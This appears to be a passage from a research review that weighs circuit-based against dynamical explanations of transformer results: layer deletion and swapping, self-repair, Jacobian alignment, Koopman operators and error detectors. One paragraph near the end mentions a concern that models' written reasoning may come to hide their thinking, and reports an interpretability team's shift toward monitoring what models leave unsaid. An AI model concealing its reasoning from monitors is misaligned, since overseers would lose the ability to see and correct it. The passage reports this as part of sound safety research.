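Several findings about trained transformers have both a circuit description and a dynamical one, so we can compare how much each description predicts. A description predicts a finding if someone could have derived the finding from it before the experiment. If it just gives the finding a new name afterwards, such as calling a set of states a basin because they all lead to the same output, it only restates the finding.

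### Deleting and swapping layers

Trained transformers often keep working when a layer is missing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

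Deleting layer $l$ leaves out its addition $f_l$. Swapping it with the next layer keeps both additions but changes what each layer receives. If $D_l$ is again the derivative of what layer $l$ adds, the swap changes the resulting state by about

$$D_l f_{l+1} - D_{l+1} f_l.$$

This difference is small if the two layers do nearly the same thing, as in a smooth flow, or if neither layer responds much to what the other adds, as when they belong to separate circuits. A model's ability to survive a swap is therefore not evidence for one description over the other. The greater robustness of deeper models isn't either, because each layer in a deeper model contributes a smaller share of the total, whether the layers follow a flow or average their errors as Liu and colleagues propose.

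Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how strongly layers depend on each other in Llama 3.1 70B. Using ten GSM8K problems, they skipped one layer at a time and computed how much each later layer's addition changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later additions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the layers in the second half were about as important for the output probabilities as the earlier ones.

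This experiment comes close to the replay control, since the gap left by the missing layer remains if later additions do not change. The second half of Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems to tolerate a missing layer without pulling the state back. Small changes could still add up, since 20 later layers could fill the gap if each shifted its addition by 5% in the right direction. Csordás and colleagues measured only the size of the changes, but the effect on the output suggests that the later layers do not fill the gap.

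A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers near the top. A circuit description explains this well. Attention is the only route from one token to another, so what a layer writes cannot affect later tokens unless a later attention head reads it. A dynamical description of the full state can represent the same fact as a block of near-zero entries in a Jacobian, but it doesn't explain why they are near zero. Neither description predicted that the effect on later tokens would become small about halfway through the model.

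Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. This had little effect on later tokens for most pairs of layers, but a larger effect for a few pairs, often many layers apart. Csordás and colleagues interpret these pairs as mechanisms like the induction head. An average growth rate per layer would not reveal them.

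Another result from the same paper fits the dynamical description better. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a deep Qwen model from those of an independently trained, shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the deeper model takes smaller steps along a similar path, as one would expect if depth acts like time. Models also did not use more layers for questions with more reasoning steps, although a circuit that solves the steps one after another would seem to need them. But the layers could match this way without a flow. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, and one would expect the same match if each stage takes up a fixed share of the layers.

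*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports a limit to this robustness. Deleting or inserting layers reduced accuracy to zero on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, so the paper's experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B used multiple-choice questions instead. Errors can accumulate as a model generates text. A model that picks an acceptable token 95% of the time will write 100 acceptable tokens in a row only 0.6% of the time. However, Qwen3-8B kept its GSM8K accuracy when Sukthanker and Cameron repeated a well-chosen block.

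### Components that make up for missing ones

Later components sometimes respond when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) finds that when language models recall facts, disabling one attention layer causes another to increase its effect on the answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, using one million tokens of text. It compares each head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on a different text. If a head contributes 2 directly but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up for 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed partial compensation.

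In dynamical terms, the displacement in this example shrinks to a quarter of its size along the direction that the output step uses to compute a single token's score. This measurement is better evidence of partial attraction than similar outputs alone, because it compares the displacement when it enters the stream with what remains at the end. However, it covers only that one direction, and part of the recovery may come from the final normalization, which scales up the rest of the vector when removing a head's output makes the vector shorter.

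A diagram of the circuit in the intact model would predict the full drop of 2. A claim that the later layers attract states along this direction would predict a smaller drop, but would not identify which component causes the recovery. Circuit researchers can then find that component and investigate what it reads. *The Hydra Effect* points out that the compensation also creates a problem for circuit research, because one could attribute the answer to either the original attention layer or the circuits that replace it.

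These findings could be consistent with the small changes in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. A head is only a small part of a layer, so later layers could make up for much of its effect with adjustments that are small compared with their total additions. It is unclear whether the same compensation contributes to the stable regions around natural states.

### Directions that neighbouring layers stretch

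In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts later computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of text, then averaged each layer's Jacobian over the samples.

A singular value decomposition, $J_l = U_l \Sigma_l V_l^\top$, lists the directions that a layer stretches (the columns of $V_l$), from most to least, together with the directions it sends them to (the columns of $U_l$). Fernando and Guitchounts kept the first 64 columns of each and measured how well one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions:

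$$\tfrac{1}{64}\,\big\|U_l^\top V_{l+1}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect match gives 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random directions give about $64/4096$, or 0.016.

| Model | Full Jacobian | Without the skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 |
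| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Gemma's full Jacobians were also no better aligned than chance. The main exception was layers 6 to 14, in the middle of the trained OLMo model, where the values without the skip connection reached 0.09 to 0.15. Fernando and Guitchounts take the low values as support for Elhage and colleagues' picture of the residual stream as a shared workspace. On this view, a layer writes its results where any later layer can read them, rather than passing them specifically to the next one.

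If the circuit picture is right, alignment between neighbouring layers should be low, since the layers that work together may be far apart. But alignment is also at chance in untrained OLMo, so the measurement cannot distinguish a workspace from a network with no organization. Comparing distant layers that belong to a known circuit would be a better test.

Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians also leave out much of what circuits do. They passed the last token's vector through each layer without the earlier tokens, so every head could attend only to that token. An induction head reads from an earlier token, which this setup removes. Aubry and colleagues studied more than 30 models and found that the singular vectors of different layers do align, and that the alignment is correlated with benchmark scores ($R^2 = 0.80$). Fernando and Guitchounts cite this study and list differences between the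 methods, but do not test which one causes the disagreement.

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were complex, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as rotation at every depth. The percentage alone is not a sign of organized rotation, because nearly 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix with 4,096 rows are also complex. Such a matrix has only about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/\pi} \approx 51$ real eigenvalues.

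They also found that the layers of Llama become more nearly symmetric with depth. Their measure of this, which compares the directions a layer stretches with the directions it sends them to, rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Without the skip connection, it stayed below about 0.20. The increase therefore comes mostly from the skip connection, which makes up more of the Jacobian as the layers' own contributions shrink relative to it.

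The strongest dynamical finding comes from multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers, from first to last. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the effective number of directions in this product was only about 7 out of 4,096 in Llama, and about 6 in Gemma. To find the cause, they split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a part that feeds one direction into another, like the entry 2 in the matrix $A$ used earlier. Removing the second part raised Llama's effective number from 7.1 to 45.4, and replacing it with a random matrix of the same magnitude raised it to 216. The concentration into a few directions therefore depends on learned structure, not just on how large the entries are.

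Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven input directions survive passing through Llama, but the effective number does not show this, because it weights directions by the square of their stretching. If a stack stretches one direction 100-fold and keeps 99 others at their original size, the effective number is 1.1, though all 100 directions survive.

The experiment altered the matrices and multiplied them again but did not change the running model, so it does not show that the concentration affects what the model writes. No circuit description predicts the concentration, because it depends on all the paths together. One could turn the concentration into an explanation of behaviour by using the product of the Jacobians to predict which changes to a new prompt the model will ignore.

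### One linear rule for many layers

Another approach is to look for a linear rule behind the nonlinear layers. Let $\psi(x)$ be any number computed from the state $x$, such as one of its coordinates. The Koopman operator replaces $\psi(x)$ with $\psi(F(x))$, its value one step later. The operator is linear even if $F$ is not, because the later value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their later values. In practice, researchers choose a finite list of quantities and fit a matrix that predicts their next values from their current ones. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the modes, which are directions in the state space along which the fitted rule only stretches, shrinks or rotates the state.

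Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, used the coordinates themselves. For each of 57 exam subjects, they used 100 questions to fit one matrix to every layer transition in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. The predicted next state was off by an average of 18.4% of the actual state's length. They describe the map from layer to layer as nearly linear in the middle of the model, where the matrix explained about 99% of the next state.

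The matrix is this accurate mostly because the state changes little. On five subjects, the fitted matrix had an error of 0.190, while predicting no change had an error of 0.245. Kayal and Dashti define the share explained as one minus the squared error, so an error of 0.245 counts as 94% explained. At the first layer, the matrix did slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros, and at the last layer it explained only 73%. Kayal and Dashti do not report measuring these errors on separate test questions.

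A nonlinear version had an error of at least 0.64, much worse than predicting no change. It was evidently a poor fit, so this result does not show that a linear rule is sufficient.

The 50 leading modes identified the subject of the questions well. When Kayal and Dashti split a subject's questions into two halves and fitted a matrix to each, the two sets of modes matched each other better than they matched any other subject's modes 97% of the time. But questions about chemistry, for example, share words and topics, so the region their states occupy may be enough to identify the subject, without any information about how the states move. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the modes with a static summary, such as the average state.

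Dhor and Chen tested on held-out data whether using one matrix for many layers is justified. They used a list of quantities, some of them nonlinear, and included what attention adds as an input. The table gives the relative prediction errors.

| Model | Separate matrix for each layer | One matrix for all layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 |

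The single matrix was worse in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3-8B-Base. Eigenvalues typically differed 3 to 12 times as much between neighbouring layers as between two estimates for the same layer, each made from half the data. A single matrix can therefore be a rough summary, but its eigenvalues describe an average over layers that measurably differ.

In one check, Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the state's length to their list. The largest eigenvalue was then close to the measured growth factor in length per layer. In GPT-2 small, for example, the eigenvalue was 1.137 and the growth factor was 1.111. This agreement shows that the fit captures the growth but doesn't explain it, since a matrix fitted to states that lengthen by 11% per layer should have an eigenvalue of roughly 1.11.

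The same paper contains the most direct comparison between modes and a known circuit. Given "After Ana and Ben arrived, Ben handed the keys to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Ana". Earlier research identified the heads responsible for this behaviour, including name movers, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Dhor and Chen measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's on 4,096 prompts of this kind. At layer 9, removing the eight modes that contributed most to this gap shrank it by 25%. Removing eight principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, shrank it by 60%. Removing random directions never shrank it by more than 7%.

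The modes therefore matter for the behaviour, but they predict it less well than directions chosen without information about movement between layers. They also do not correspond to the known circuit. Even 96 of the 128 modes captured only 26% of the space the name movers write to, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. When Dhor and Chen repeated the selection on new data, the 16 most important modes overlapped with the original 16 by only 29%.

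The principal components lost most of their advantage over the modes when predicting states more layers ahead. On a scale where 0 is the best possible linear prediction and 1 is a random one, the gap between the two methods fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead. The modes never clearly did better than the principal components.

### Detecting wrong answers from motion

If the computation is in the motion of the state, that motion alone should be enough to recognize a reasoning error. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B processes a question with each possible answer in turn, and a detector uses the internal states to pick the answer that looks correct.

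The single-state detector is a linear classifier applied to the state at one layer. The motion detector uses only what every layer adds at every token. The combined detector uses the motion and two reduced descriptions of the state: which of 128 learned regions the last token falls in, and the direction of the answer's vectors at six middle layers. Each detector is trained on one benchmark, and the table gives its average accuracy on seven others, in percent.

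| Benchmark used for training | Single state | Motion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

The motion detector usually transferred to new benchmarks better than the single-state detector, possibly because subtracting neighbouring states removes details of wording that stay the same from layer to layer. But the subtraction also removes useful information. On ARC-Challenge itself, the motion detector reached 62.2% and the single-state detector 69.0%. The paper concludes that motion "under-determines the computation", because adding the same thing to different states can have different consequences. Making the motion detector four times as wide did not close its gap with the combined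 detector.

This conclusion applies to motion without the state. A dynamical system consists of states and a rule that moves them, so keeping only the movements discards part of the dynamical description. In principle, the missing information is small, because adding the movements to the initial vectors recovers every later state. But the motion detector does not receive the initial vectors and may not learn to add up the movements accurately.

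Motion still seems to contribute something, because each of the combined detector's three parts, when scoring answers separately, got some questions right that the other two missed. The combined detector also recognized factual errors without being trained on them, but on three of four factual tests, using the model's own probabilities identified the correct answer more often.

The detectors show that some patterns in the states accompany wrong answers. No experiment changed a pattern to see whether the model's answer would change, so these results don't establish that the patterns cause the errors. The motion detector therefore predicts which answers are wrong but doesn't explain why, in either dynamical or circuit terms.

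### Tracing wrong answers to parts of the model

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, intervened on a case of wrong multiple-choice answers. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy dropped to 48.1%.

To find the cause, they used features, directions in the model's internal states that an auxiliary network had learned. If the receiving token's vector $x_i$ is a sum of features $q_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the source token's vector $x_j$ is a sum of features $k_n$ with strengths $b_n$, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair:

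$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; q_m^\top W_{QK}\,k_n.$$

A negative term makes the head attend less to the source token. Goel and colleagues found that a refusal feature in the receiving token combined with harm features in the source token to lower the attention scores of the correct option. The heads that normally select that option then did not attend to it. Reversing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

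This explanation identifies the parts, describes how they interact and predicts the effect of an intervention. In dynamical terms, one could say that the harmful statement pushes the state into a refusal basin, but this would only restate the change in the answers and would not lead anyone to look for a negative interaction inside particular heads. The circuit explanation could still be incomplete, because the refusal feature may also affect the answer by other routes. Reversing the feature only where these heads read it would be a stricter test. Anthropic's interpretability team, which published the result, presents it as preliminary.

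An attribution graph traces many such connections at once for a single prompt. It shows which features were active and estimates how much each contributed to later features and to the output. The usual method holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show what a head copied but not why the head attended there. The analysis of feature pairs helps explain why. In a later note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

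The features depend partly on the auxiliary network. When Dhor and Chen trained such networks on GPT-2 small from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was only 0.526. Two researchers could therefore trace the same behaviour in the same model and draw graphs made of different features. The eigenvalues of a fitted Koopman matrix are more reproducible when the list of quantities stays fixed, but as the test with Ana and Ben showed, we learn much less from them about how the model produces its answer.

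Some leading teams no longer make complete circuit descriptions their main goal. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that its priorities had shifted over the past year. One reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring what models do not say aloud, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier (Nanda and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Neither change is evidence for dynamical explanations, because a list of components that is too long to complete can still explain particular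 behaviours better than any growth rate does.

### Whether any explanation is only dynamical

For ordinary transformers, none of these cases yields an explanation of behaviour that requires the dynamical vocabulary. The concentration of small changes into a few directions comes closest, since a list of components would not be enough to find it, but nobody has yet used it to predict what a model will do. Looped models do provide one such explanation, in which a fixed point of the repeated block accounts for why each layer's attention pattern settles from one pass to the next.
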